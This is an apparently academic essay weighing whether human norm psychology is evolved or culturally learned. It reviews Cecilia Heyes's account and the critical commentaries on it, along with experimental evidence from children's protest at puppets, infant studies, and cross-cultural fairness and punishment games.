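Several of the 2023 commentaries on Heyes's article question the model itself. According to Heyes's reply, the philosopher Kim Sterelny suggested that norms are a distinctive subject but that people don't think about them in a distinctive way. On this view, people might reason from "guests eat first" the same way they reason from "wet wood doesn't burn".

Heyes concedes that Sterelny may be right to doubt that learning norms produces a specialised mechanism. On one theory, people reason about permission using learned rules that apply only to permission, such as "If the action is to be taken, then the precondition must be satisfied". On a rival theory, they use the same "mental models" for every subject. Heyes finds the evidence for specialised rules persuasive, but most of it comes from Western participants and a single puzzle, the Wason selection task, in which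 people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. If Sterelny is right, children could still learn all their norms and normative concepts from others, and Heyes would have to give up only the claim about a specialised mechanism.

Another commentator, Joshua Knobe, suggested that people have a single kind of mental representation that mixes how things are with how they ought to be. Heyes welcomes this idea. She would expect other animals to have such mixed representations too, and she thinks that explicit thought lets humans separate how things are from how they ought to be. The gadget's function would then be to enable people to say that something is wrong even though everybody does it.

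Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, objects that Heyes leaves out the felt pressure to follow a norm. He imagines talking to a colleague whose contract he knows is about to end. Keeping quiet would be much easier, and he tells himself to do so, but the pressure builds until he feels he has to tell the colleague. None of the processes in Heyes's model seems to explain this pressure, since speaking up will make the conversation less predictable and bring him only discomfort, and his explicit reasoning is against it.

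Birch considers the reply that being a good colleague is a skill that has become automatic, like driving. He objects that a skilled tennis player can choose to play badly with her children, while people feel the pressure of a norm even when they intend to break it. But reading is a learned skill too, and practised readers cannot choose to stop recognising words. Recognising a word, though, doesn't push anyone into an unpleasant conversation. Heyes's model might explain such a push, since years of approval for honesty could have made honesty rewarding in itself. It is unclear whether that reward would be strong enough in Birch's example. Birch also mentions a richer alternative from the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks the emotional system constantly simulates possible actions and their consequences without our noticing. On that view, Birch feels pressure because he has unconsciously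 pictured the colleague opening the formal letter.

Heyes agrees that she neglected feeling, a complaint Theriault also made. But she suspects that in Birch's position she would feel only a general sense of conflict, as she does when she can't decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket. Since nobody knows which reaction is more typical, she doesn't want to define norm psychology by a feeling of obligation. That is a reasonable way to limit the subject, but it doesn't explain why some people do feel obligated.

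Germar and Mojzisch advised Heyes to drop the division into implicit and explicit systems. They worried that the division makes hypotheses hard to falsify and forces her to explain how children get from one system to the other. Heyes replies that researchers can't test the framework as a whole but can test particular hypotheses within it. She regards the need to explain the transition as an advantage, because nativists tend to assume that the important abilities are in the genes from the start and so avoid explaining how they develop. But she admits that she has no detailed model of how hearing normative language produces normative thought. This is a serious gap, because the step from sharing for smiles to holding the rule "we share" is where her account differs most from a theory of simple reward learning.

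The philosopher Ross Pain, one of the commentators, used stone tools to date the first norm gadget to at least 300,000 years ago, and attributed it to *Homo heidelbergensis* and perhaps late *Homo erectus*. Heyes had earlier suggested that distinctively human mechanisms began to evolve culturally around 250,000 years ago, when a changing climate altered human populations. In her reply to Pain, she notes that such estimates depend on large assumptions about the thinking that toolmaking requires. She also asks whether an early date would make a gadget more or less likely than an instinct.

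### Why useful gadgets might not become instincts

Critics of cognitive gadgets often argue that a way of thinking every child at first had to learn from others would, over many generations, have come to depend more on genes and less on teaching. Children with mutations that let them learn it with less help would have had an advantage. Biologists call this process genetic assimilation.

Heyes answers that children may already have learned the skill so easily and reliably that these mutations made little difference. If nearly everyone learns a way of thinking from ordinary conversation, a child who needs slightly less conversation to learn it gains little. She accepts that genetic assimilation is plausible too, so she looks for evidence in research on "preparedness", the ease with which animals and people learn certain things, such as avoiding a food that made them ill or fearing snakes.

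Many researchers think these cases involve special learning mechanisms. After reviewing 50 years of this research, Heyes concludes that genetic evolution mainly changed what learners notice and what motivates them. For example, snakes attract attention more readily than flowers, but people unlearn a fear of snakes as quickly as a fear of something harmless, and instructions change both fears equally easily. She compares the genetic changes to changes in a computer's connections to its scanner and printer that leave its central processing unchanged. If genetic assimilation generally works this way, it would have helped children take in social information without giving them an inherited way of reasoning about norms.

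This is an argument by analogy from fear and taste, which are much older than human norms. It also allows for genes that serve norms in particular. A mutation that made children especially alert to disapproval would change attention only slightly, but it might have spread because it helped them learn norms. If humans have many such mutations, the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

Heyes had offered a different reason in 2019, that gadgets must keep up with things that change too fast for genes. People need to imitate new rituals, for example, and to work out who currently knows most about what. This explains well why genes don't specify particular rules, such as rules about hats, but less well why they wouldn't supply the general idea that some actions are required, which would be useful under any set of rules. Heyes could answer that this idea varies too. She predicts that societies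 differ in how they think about rightness as well as in what they think is right, and evidence of such differences would make her argument much stronger.

### Shared intentionality

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with many of Heyes's criticisms of the evolved account but think her alternative assumes too little. They defend a view associated with the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that normative thought grows out of shared intentionality, the inherited capacity for joint goals and attitudes. A girl building a tower with her father understands it as something "we" are doing, so she can also understand that there is a right way for us to do it. People also use this capacity to pretend, converse and work in teams.

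The main disagreement with Heyes is over whether young children only track how often things happen and what follows from them. Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds enforced a rule selectively, depending on whether the players had agreed to it, whether the offender had acted freely and whether the offender belonged to the child's own group. In pretend games, children defended the "correct" use of an object even when that use was unfamiliar, which they should not have done if they simply disliked unfamiliar behaviour.

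Heyes admires this research but thinks its method is too weak, because the researchers confirm predictions derived from shared intentionality without finding a case where a simpler theory predicts something different. She has a point about rewards, since children might have learned from experience when protest meets with approval. But many of the experiments controlled for familiarity, so they are evidence against the simplest version of her account of enforcement. They do not show that shared intentionality is inherited, because children have spent a great deal of time playing with adults by the age of two, and the poverty–wealth scheme applies to this capacity as much as to any other.

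The encyclopedia entry *Normativity* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2024) calls Heyes's position "radical moral empiricism" and describes it as the view that people acquire norms through general associative and reinforcement learning. This description fits the implicit half of her model but omits the explicit half, in which children learn a specialised way of thinking through conversation.

Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023) give culture an even larger role. In *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, they argue that culture also produced the way people think about groups. Heyes is sympathetic, but she says genetically inherited tendencies in thinking about groups would not refute her account of norms, because they would only remove one source of cultural variation. She is also drawn to Birch's toolmaking theory, though she thinks people inherit skill with norms culturally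 rather than genetically.

### Pluralism about norms

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, reject the assumption that all norms depend on the same kind of psychology. They start from the concept of a normative regularity, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". Queuing qualifies because people react badly to anyone who pushes in, but opening doors with the right hand doesn't, because nobody minds if someone uses the left. The definition doesn't specify any psychological process, so researchers can apply it to infants and other animals without first settling what normative thought is.

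Westra and Andrews describe five ways people may come to follow such a pattern. They may read a sign in the park telling them to clean up after their dogs. They may notice their companions' displeasure and infer what those companions expected. They may copy the majority or someone prestigious. They may learn from rewards and punishments without ever forming a rule, like a newcomer who stands still on an escalator and starts walking after people push past her. They may also inherit dispositions that support certain norms, such as a sensitivity to infants that underlies norms of childcare.

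If this is right, the question of whether norm psychology is inherited or learned may have different answers for childcare and for escalators, and even for two people on the same escalator. But even if people acquire norms by several routes, a single specialised mechanism could still take information from all of them. Sripada and Stich's model is compatible with several triggers for norm learning. The pluralist case would be stronger if norms acquired in different ways also worked differently afterwards. Someone who walks up the escalator only to avoid being jostled might comply without criticising those who stand, while someone who learned a rule might comply and also criticise. The experiments on institutions that Heyes cites found a split of this kind between giving and punishing.

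## Experiments with infants and preschool children

Much of the evidence on how early children enforce norms comes from one kind of experiment. An adult shows a three-year-old a game called "daxing", played on a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end. To dax, she fits two pieces of wood together to make a bat, then pushes a block along the board until it drops into the gutter. She also tips the board so that the block slides down, but treats this as a mistake. The child has a turn. Then a second adult brings in a hand puppet called Max, who announces that he is going to dax and tips the board. Many children object, sometimes saying things like "No! It does not go like this!" Psychologists call this normative protest. It is enforcement in Heyes's sense, and seems to be commentary too.

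### The daxing experiments

*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) ran this experiment with 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German daycare centres. Each child also did control tasks, in which the adult presented two actions as equally good and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Max did the same thing in both kinds of task, so a child who simply disliked seeing the board tipped should have objected just as often in the control tasks.

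The three-year-olds used normative language more often when Max had made a mistake. The two-year-olds did not, but both age groups protested more at mistakes when the researchers also counted commands such as "Take the stick!" The article shows the amount of protest only in a bar chart. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, read the chart as showing that three-year-olds protested normatively about half the time they had the chance.

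In a further experiment, with another 24 three-year-olds, the puppet's action was already familiar to the children. Each child first built things with blocks with an adult. They then played a game in which one block served as a die, and a player could put a block through a hole in a wall only when the die came up blue. Max then arrived and said either that he would join the game or that he would rather build. In both cases, he built with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he would join the game. Two-year-olds who played a simpler version showed the same difference, though they gave Max orders rather than telling him how the game is played.

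### A norm from a single action

In the daxing games, the adult told the children which action was right. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested what happens when nobody tells them. Each experiment had 48 children aged 36 to 40 months from a German city.

In the first, an adult took an object and a tool out of her bag, laughed in surprise and did something pointless with them, such as pushing the object forward with the flat end of the tool. A third of the children saw her do this after she had looked at them and said "Look!" Another third saw a stranger at a neighbouring table do it deliberately while apparently minding her own business. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" The puppet was "asleep" throughout. He woke up after the child had been given the object and tool,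 and moved the object in a different way with much the same result.

The second experiment used rubbish. The adult found things such as a damaged snail shell, a piece of bark and some crumpled cardboard on the child's chair and put them in a trash bag. Later the adult or the stranger took them out and improvised an action with them. Nothing about the objects suggested that they had a proper use.

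Each child had four chances to protest. The table gives the average number of times they did so.

| How the child saw the action | First experiment (tools from a bag) | Second experiment (rubbish) |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the child | 1.56 of 4 | 0.94 of 4 |
| Done deliberately by a stranger | 1.13 of 4 | 0.81 of 4 |
| Done by accident | 0.38 of 4 | 0.19 of 4 |

In both experiments, the children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents. Whether the adult had addressed them made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" because they seem to see rules where there are none.

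The behaviour was less common than the label suggests. Even in the condition with the most protest, children let the puppet's action pass about six times in ten, and with rubbish more than three times in four. The count also included children who showed the puppet the adult's way without using normative words, and children who told on him ("He does it differently!"). Shyness may have kept some children quiet. In the 2008 study, children who helped or corrected Max more readily during the warm-up tasks protested more later, even after controlling for age, so a child who said nothing may still have noticed a mistake.

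### Two readings of the protest

The rich reading is that the child has inferred a rule. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call children's grasp of such norms "agent-neutral", meaning the child takes the rule to apply to anyone who plays, not only to herself.

On Heyes's lean reading, the child can protest without thinking of a rule. As in Heyes's account of early enforcement, the child dislikes the surprise and has learned that saying "No!" works. She saw the adult's action only moments ago, which is enough to make a different one unexpected, and she may also feel that she is about to miss the smiles that copying adults usually brings. Heyes thinks the rich reading is especially unlikely for the 2016 experiments, because the children had no evidence that the stranger's action was usual or that anyone approved of it, and so had no grounds for stating a rule.

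But the lean reading has trouble explaining the results for accidental actions. The adult's movement and its outcome were the same whether or not she meant it, so the puppet's action should have been equally surprising in every condition. Heyes can answer that children have rarely been rewarded for copying someone who fumbles. The children's own turn with the objects may also have made the deliberate action more familiar than the accidental one by the time the puppet woke up, if they imitated it more often. Rakoczy and colleagues cite evidence that even children of 14 to 18 months imitate deliberate actions more than accidental ones, and the three-year-olds may have done the same.

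Heyes proposes two experiments to decide between the readings. One would make the puppet's "wrong" action as familiar to the child as the "right" one. If the lean reading is correct, protest should decline as the wrong action becomes more familiar. The other would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. On the lean reading, children should then protest when the puppet copies the adult instead of when it doesn't. On the rich reading, neither change should affect protest much.

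She suggests a similar test for the children's own copying. If this copying comes from general learning, children should easily learn to copy other children, members of other groups or people who handled the object carelessly when rewarded for it. If it comes from an inherited drive to act like one's group, they should find this hard or impossible to learn.

These predictions are less clear-cut than they look. If a child who looks for rules is rewarded for doing the opposite of what an adult did, she could infer that the game is to do the opposite, and she would then object to a puppet who copied the adult. Likewise, if she saw many people do the "wrong" action, she could reasonably conclude that it is allowed. A fair test therefore has to make the wrong action familiar without suggesting that the game permits it.

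The block-building experiment of 2008 came close to this. Max performed the same familiar building action whether or not he had said he was joining the game, yet the children protested mainly when he had. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy pointed to this kind of control for familiarity in their reply to Heyes. Heyes still wanted experiments designed to test the two readings against each other, and in 2023 she said these were yet to come.

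She also cites a study that recorded preschool children's brain activity while they looked at pictures of people being harmed. Early brain responses, which reflect perception and attention, differed between children who had previously protested when an adult ripped a page out of a library book and children who had kept quiet. This fits the lean reading, but a child who knows a rule against harm might also pay more attention to such pictures.

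### What else might children be protesting about?

Another complication besides familiarity is that when Max says "I'm gonna dax" and then builds, he breaks the rules of daxing and also fails to do what he said he would do. Brandl and colleagues point out that children notice this kind of mismatch very early. By 16 months they look longer when an adult uses the wrong name for a common object, and they correct the speaker.

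To separate the two, Brandl and colleagues acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. A father explained the traffic lights to his children, and each child figure then said it would cross the road. When a figure crossed on red, only 5 of the 37 children (14%) said anything about it, although 97% had answered questions about the rule correctly. When a figure walked across the yard instead of crossing the road as it had announced, 15 children (41%) spoke up, and six used words such as "wrong" or "have to". Watching a story doesn't seem to have made the children shy, because 15 of 32 children (47%) protested in normative language when the researchers acted out the daxing game with miniature figures.

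So children may know a rule and still say nothing when someone breaks it, and they may use normative language when nobody has broken the rule being tested. But the study was small and tested only one familiar rule. The children may have seen many people cross on red, in which case the lean reading would predict little surprise. They may also have thought that a person who says she will do something ought to do it, which would also be a norm.

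Other experiments found protest without any mismatch between words and actions. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) used location to mark the game. Familiar objects had their ordinary use in one place and a special function in another, so using them in the ordinary way was a mistake only in the second place. Three-year-olds were sensitive to the difference. The puppet's announcement is therefore unlikely to explain all the protest. A subtler version of the lean reading remains possible, because the ordinary action was also less expected in the place where the child had just played the game.

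Children who protest may be defending the adult's authority rather than a rule. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing game, many children looked to the experimenter first and intervened only when she ignored them. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) found that children protested more when the adult had seemed to recognise the objects ("I will do that now, yes") than when she had seemed to be making something up. The children may have taken her confidence as a sign that she knew the proper way, or as a sign of what she wanted.

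Later studies count against a simple version of this explanation. The stranger in the 2016 experiments had no role in the game, yet children defended her way of doing things about as often as they defended the way of the adult who had addressed them. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children chose the items they liked, then heard someone recommend different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described the recommendation as the norm than as a personal preference, and it didn't matter whether the speaker was an adult or another child.

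A child who protests might also be trying to help a puppet who seems incompetent. In a study of Turkish two- and three-year-olds by Tunçgenç and colleagues, the puppet's hands were tied and he tried in vain to use the bat before resorting to the wrong action. The children offered more help than when he was free to act properly, but they did not protest any less in normative terms. This result conflicts with the experiments in which young children considered whether an offender had acted freely. If the result is right, some of what researchers count as normative protest is closer to advice.

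Brandl and colleagues suggest looking for signs of normative understanding other than protest. In their example, a mother comes to turn off her daughter's light before eight o'clock, the agreed bedtime. If the girl points to the clock before she complains, she shows that she knows when the rule applies, which complaining alone would not show.

### From "common" to "right"

Both readings assume that a child's surprise at an unusual action can be separated from her sense that it is wrong. Research on what people mean by "normal" makes this doubtful. Steven Roberts and colleagues studied how children move from beliefs about what a group does to beliefs about what its members should do. In one experiment, children disapproved of someone who listened to a different kind of music from the rest of the group. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe studied the same shift in adults, using fictional hunting tools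 called stagnars.

Heyes cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries about questionable behaviour such as casual sex and paying cash to avoid tax. The more common people thought a behaviour was, the more justifiable they tended to find it. Causation could run in either direction, since people who see nothing wrong with paying cash to avoid tax may assume that everybody does it. The stagnar experiment is better evidence that frequency affects judgment, because the researchers controlled how often each length appeared.

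Children sometimes copy what a group does even when the group approves of someone who acts differently. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, four people opened a box in one way to get a toy, and a fifth person opened it in another way. The first four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference. As the title indicates, the group's actions influenced children more than its reactions did. If children were mainly tracking approval, they should have copied the fifth person more when the group approved of her.

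*Why do preschoolers perpetuate inequalities?* suggests that preschoolers who see one person with more than another may conclude that that person is supposed to have more. They could also have learned this from adults who talk as if the difference were justified.

These findings strengthen Heyes's objection to the idea of a mechanism that deals only with what people are required to do. She allows that how common a behavior is might influence such a mechanism while it is immature, as in very young children, or under strain, as when adults have to answer quickly. But it should not have this influence throughout life and in unhurried judgments. Children and adults also disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species, even though the animals have not broken any human group's norm. This suggests a general habit of expecting members of a category to be alike.

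A defender of the evolved account could argue that the mechanism errs on the side of caution, since mistaking a habit for a rule does little harm, while mistaking a rule for a habit may lead to punishment. Heyes calls this a fudge unless its defenders can say in which ancestral conditions the error was useful and show that people make it in similar conditions today. That seems fair. But the tendency to mistake habits for rules also weakens the case that the lean reading is the simpler explanation of protest. If a three-year-old's idea of how a game goes already mixes what people do with what they should do, she may be both surprised by the puppet and convinced that he is wrong.

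### Infants who prefer helpers

Infants are too young to protest in words, so researchers look at what they reach for or how they react to a scene. In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants under a year old judge others by their behavior. The infants watched a character struggle to climb a hill while one figure pushed it up and another pushed it down, and most then reached for the helper. Many people took this as a sign that social evaluation begins before much learning is possible.

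In the ManyBabies 4 project, many laboratories repeated the hill experiment with a shared procedure and did not find that infants reliably preferred the helper. The preference may be weaker than it first seemed, appear at a later age or depend on details of the original display. Arguments for an evolved norm psychology should not rest on this experiment.

Even a reliable preference for helpers would not have shown much about norms. Heyes cites a study of brain activity that did find infants were more likely to approach helpers, but it traced the preference to the same processes that make infants approach or avoid inanimate objects. An infant may also like the helper because upward movement is more fun to watch, or because the climber's success is more pleasant than its failure, without thinking that people ought to help.

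*Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* tested infants' expectations about conformity more directly. As in the protest experiments, one individual performed a new and arbitrary action on an object and another performed a different one. The researchers measured whether 11-month-olds were surprised when others approved of an individual who had not conformed or disapproved of one who had. The infants' pupils indicated surprise, but their looking times did not differ. The result needs repeating, especially given what happened to the hill experiment. Infants also begin to imitate simple actions with objects at around 9 to 12 months, so by 11 months they may already have noticed that adults smile at them for copying.

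### What one society at one age can show

The protest experiments show that many German three-year-olds correct other people over arbitrary actions and take the situation into account when they do. These results rule out some simple theories of how enforcement works at that age, but they are much weaker evidence about where the ability comes from, because nobody recorded what the children had seen and heard in their first three years.

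The children in the 2016 experiments seemed to supply a rule that nobody had given them, but this may not be the kind of poverty of the stimulus that points to genes. They lacked information about one particular action, but they may have had plenty about arbitrary actions in general. A child at daycare learns that there is a right way to hold scissors, put chairs away and play each game, often only after doing it wrong. She could reasonably expect the next odd thing an adult does with an object to have a right way too. Similarly, children who have learned to form the past tense with "-ed" say "goed" without having been taught it, and nobody concludes from this that the "-ed" rule is innate.

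Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, criticise the assumption that abilities which appear early are human universals that culture has probably not shaped. For example, some researchers treated smiling as a mark of real joint attention, in which an infant shares attention to an object with someone else. Such smiling is common in Western samples but less common among infants in other settings. If culture affects behaviour in infancy, it has had ample time to affect the behaviour of three-year-olds who tell a puppet how to dax.

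Comparing two-year-olds with three-year-olds doesn't show whether norm psychology is evolved or learned. Three-year-olds protest more explicitly when a puppet breaks the rules of a game, but they have also had another year of growth, language and correction by adults. To separate these influences, researchers would have to record how often adults and other children tell a child "that's not how it goes", and then test whether children who hear it more start protesting earlier. A stronger test would give some children extra experience of games that have no right way to play, and see whether they become slower to correct the puppet. Comparisons with societies where adults rarely instruct children would also help, provided that children there feel equally free to correct a stranger's puppet.

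## Comparing children's fairness and conformity across societies

Most studies that compare children across societies use simplified versions of the games that economists use with adults. They test whether a child will give up sweets, stickers or tokens to treat someone fairly, or to punish someone who was unfair. The German three-year-olds who corrected a puppet, by contrast, did not have to give up anything to do so.

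In a dictator-type choice, the child decides how to divide rewards with another child, who has no say. In the inequity game, an experimenter divides the rewards and the child accepts or rejects the division. If she rejects it, neither child gets anything. In the third-party punishment game, the child has three tokens and hears how one stranger treated another. She can give up one token to make the first stranger lose one too.

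| Situation | If the child gives nothing up | If the child gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards with another child | 2 for her, 0 for the other child | 1 each |
| An unequal split that favours the other child | Accept: 1 for her, 4 for the other child | Reject: 0 each |
| An unequal split that favours her | Accept: 4 for her, 1 for the other child | Reject: 0 each |
| Punishing a selfish player | 3 for her, 2 for the player, 0 for the player's partner | 2 for her, 1 for the player, 0 for the partner |
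| Punishing a generous player | 3 for her, 1 for the player, 1 for the partner | 2 for her, 0 for the player, 1 for the partner |

The payoffs limit what we can infer about a child's motives from her choice. A child who rejects one sweet so that another child loses four may be spiteful. Spite is a much less likely motive when she gives up four sweets to deprive someone of one. Punishing a selfish player narrows the gap between him and his partner, while punishing a generous player creates a gap where there was none. A child who dislikes unequal outcomes would therefore punish selfish players more often than generous ones, even if she had never thought about whether people ought to punish them.

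### When giving starts to differ

House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, studied 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders, horticulturalists and city dwellers in the Americas, Oceania and Africa. When being generous meant taking one reward instead of two, children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood (roughly ages 6 to 12). Their behaviour then diverged across societies as they began to act more like the adults around them. When children could be generous without giving up a reward, societies differed little. House and colleagues saw these results as support for theories that people learn norms about cooperation that requires personal sacrifice from their culture.

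The sample averages fewer than five children per society for each year of age, which is enough to show a broad trend but too few to date the divergence precisely. Part of the early fall in generosity could come from children beginning to understand the game, since a young child who doesn't follow the payoffs and picks a tray at random will be generous half the time. The divergence could also have causes other than norms, because societies differ in wealth, schooling and how well people know each other.

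A later study, *Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019), measured norms directly in eight societies. What people in a society judged to be the correct choice predicted how its adults behaved. In six societies, children aged 4 to 15 also watched a video of a local adult before choosing between one reward each and two for themselves. The adult said that the generous choice was right, that the selfish choice was right, or that both were OK. According to ASU Now's *Choose the generous reward* (2019), children shared more when told that generosity was right and less when told that selfishness was right.

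In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) compared the same children's giving and punishing. They estimated that the videos reliably affected children in all six societies by age seven or eight. In Berlin and Phoenix, the effect may have begun before age four. By about ten, children's giving was comparable to that of local adults.

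Children seem to know what they should do long before they do it. House and colleagues cite a study in Boston in which three- and four-year-olds thought they should give away about 43% of their stickers but gave away only 13%. By seven or eight, children gave as much as they said they should. So in middle childhood, children may become more willing to act on norms rather than better able to learn them.

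### Refusing unfair shares

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, gave the inequity game to 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. The pairs came from a small town in Canada, from Boston, from Dakar in Senegal, and from villages in India, Mexico, Peru and Uganda. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other, and one of them accepted or rejected each split for both. In 429 pairs, the unequal splits gave the deciding child less than the other child, and in 437 they gave the deciding child more. All the deciding children also faced equal splits, and Blake and colleagues measured how much more often they rejected the unequal ones.

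Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than a peer. They did so by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by about ten in the Mexican village. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda came to reject getting more, and only towards the end of childhood. Blake and colleagues think culture has more influence on this second kind of refusal because it goes so strongly against the child's immediate interest.

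They offer two explanations for the first kind. It may be an early sense of fairness concerned mostly with unfairness to oneself. Or children may want to keep rivals from getting ahead, in which case they should start refusing earlier where childhood is more competitive. The Mexican children lived in a Maya village of about 500 people, and many of the pairs already knew each other, which might have made them less competitive. If so, the late age in Mexico could reflect how well the children knew their partners rather than how Maya children develop.

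Ugandan children's refusals of an advantage surprised the researchers, who had expected them mainly in Western societies. Western teachers and researchers often visited the Ugandan schools that took part and may have promoted Western ideas of fairness. Blake and colleagues suggest testing other Ugandan communities with similar norms but different institutions. If children there also refused an advantage, the visitors would be a less likely explanation.

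Children in all seven societies refused to get less than a partner, which a child could do without any norm. This refusal may also be older than humans, since some other primates seem to object to getting less than a partner. Refusing to get more than a partner looks more like obeying a norm, and it appeared in only some of the societies. This pattern makes it hard to use the study as evidence of a universal norm instinct, though an instinct for learning local norms could also produce it. Blake and colleagues did not measure what adults in each community considered fair. Children who accepted four sweets when another child got one may have been following local standards, or may have started to refuse such splits in adolescence.

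### Paying to punish

In House and colleagues' 2020 study, 603 children aged 4 to 14 played the punishment game. They came from Berlin, Phoenix, La Plata in Argentina and Pune in India, and from two rural groups, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Wichí of Argentina. Figurines represented unknown people from the child's own community. The children judged real choices made by participants in a parallel study, who lost a token whenever a child paid to punish them.

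Each child first watched one of three videos of a local adult. In the first, the adult said that the selfish choice was wrong and that it was good to take a token from anyone who made it. In the second, the adult said the same about the generous choice. In the third, the adult said that both choices were OK, and so was taking a token in either case.

The third video called everything OK, so children had to decide for themselves whom to punish. In the four cities, they reliably punished selfish players more than generous ones by the age of nine or ten. The curves for the Shuar and the Wichí had a similar shape but were too uncertain to show the same difference. Only 32 Shuar and 61 Wichí children took part, which leaves about ten Shuar children per video if the groups were equal. Children may begin to punish selfishness more at a younger age than these results suggest. In other experiments,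 American six-year-olds were already more willing to give up something of their own to punish selfishness, and House and colleagues suspect that calling everything OK weakened the difference in their own study.

The other two videos changed how children punished only in La Plata, Phoenix and Pune. From about the age of eight, children there punished selfish players more often if the adult had recommended punishing selfishness than if the adult had recommended punishing generosity. Neither video reliably changed how often they punished generous players. The children who heard that punishing generosity was good had correctly reported this when the experimenter checked their understanding, so they weren't simply doing whatever the adult told them to.

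House and colleagues suggest that children interpreted the videos in light of what they already believed. If children in Berlin were already sure that selfish people deserve punishment, a video would have little effect on them. This account is plausible for Berlin but fits the Shuar and the Wichí less well. House and colleagues think these children may have had only weak beliefs about punishing selfishness, which should be easier to change. The small samples may be the whole explanation, or the children may have been quite sure that bystanders should not interfere.

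Children in all six societies responded to a video about giving, but children in only three responded to a nearly identical video about punishing. The article presents its main results as curves and gives few effect sizes, but it does report that a statistical model performed better when it allowed these effects to differ between societies. The improvement was 22 points, with a standard error of about 10, on a measure of how well a model would predict new data.

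### Correcting each other's games

Correcting how another child plays doesn't use up any tokens, and children do it at younger ages. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2021), Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues studied 376 children aged 5 to 8 in eight societies. Three groups lived in the cities of Leipzig, La Plata and Pune. The other five lived in rural communities and were Haiǁom in Namibia, Kikuyu and Samburu in Kenya, Quechua in Bolivia and Wichí in Argentina.

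The children learned from a video how to sort 16 wooden blocks, which were red or blue and round or square. Half the children learned to sort by colour and the other half by shape, and the video presented each rule as the way to play the game. One child then watched another child who had learned the same rule play. Later the observer watched a new player who had learned the other rule. Neither child knew that their rules differed, so to the observer the player seemed to be making mistakes.

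Observers intervened about 3.6 times as often when the rules conflicted (95% interval 2.3 to 5.4). The estimates showed more intervention in every society, though in Leipzig the difference was too small to be certain. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected children in small communities to intervene less, because people who all know each other can rely on gossip and reputation. But Haiǁom children showed the largest difference and Leipzig children the smallest. Medical Xpress' *Children will confront their peers, but how they do so varies* (2021) quotes a team member who was surprised by this.

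Because the observers were correcting other children, they probably weren't just humouring an adult with a puppet. But the study does not show whether children who protest have a rule in mind or just dislike the unexpected. Each observer had practised one way of sorting and watched another child do the same, so the second player's way was both wrong and unfamiliar. The conflict also always came second, by which time some children may have felt more comfortable speaking up.

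How children intervened varied more than whether they did. Children in the five rural communities clearly preferred commands such as "No, don't do it" to statements about the rule, while those in the three cities used both about equally. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that some societies put more emphasis on justifying oneself. The low rate of intervention in Leipzig matches a survey in which German adults considered it less appropriate to confront rule-breakers than Indian and Argentinian adults did. Heyes would expect such differences in commentary, though a child who says "No!" may have the rule as clearly in mind as one who states it.

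Twenty of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. Observers had intervened about 22 times on average with these players, compared with 9 times with those who did not switch. By early school age, then, children in very different societies often give each other feedback about rules, and some change what they do as a result.

### Picking up norms from a slideshow

In these studies, somebody told the children what was right. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, tested whether children could work it out for themselves. The 99 children, aged 9 to 11 and from the Boston area, took part online at home in 2014 and 2015.

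Each child first said how many people in her own neighbourhood would do things such as recycling or keeping a parcel meant for someone else. She then divided 13 quarters between herself and an anonymous child who lived there. The children then watched a slideshow about "Neighborhood X". Half of them saw people behaving well in 11 scenes, for example waiting for a turn on a playground slide or cleaning graffiti off a wall. The other half saw the same people in the same places behaving badly, for example jumping the queue or spraying graffiti. Afterwards, the children answered the same questions about Neighborhood X and divided another 13 quarters with a child from there.

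The slideshow strongly affected what the children expected of the residents, even for three kinds of behaviour it had not shown. It had not shown anyone sharing money either, yet children who saw the badly behaved version gave a median of five quarters, compared with six for the others. Their odds of giving less were about 3.4 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 7.2). The difference between what children expected of people in their own neighbourhood and in the new one accounted for 17% of the variation in how much their giving changed. The effect did not carry over to a later task in which they could help the experimenters, where their beliefs about their own neighbourhoods were a better predictor.

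Schroeder and colleagues see this as evidence that children quickly infer local norms and conform to them. But the child who received the quarters also came from Neighborhood X. Participants had just watched its residents pocket dropped money and litter, so they may have given less because they felt a child from there deserved less, not because they had adopted the local norms. A better test would have participants play in Neighborhood X with a child who was also visiting. Participants who were conforming to local norms would still give less, while those who were judging what the child deserved would give the usual amount.

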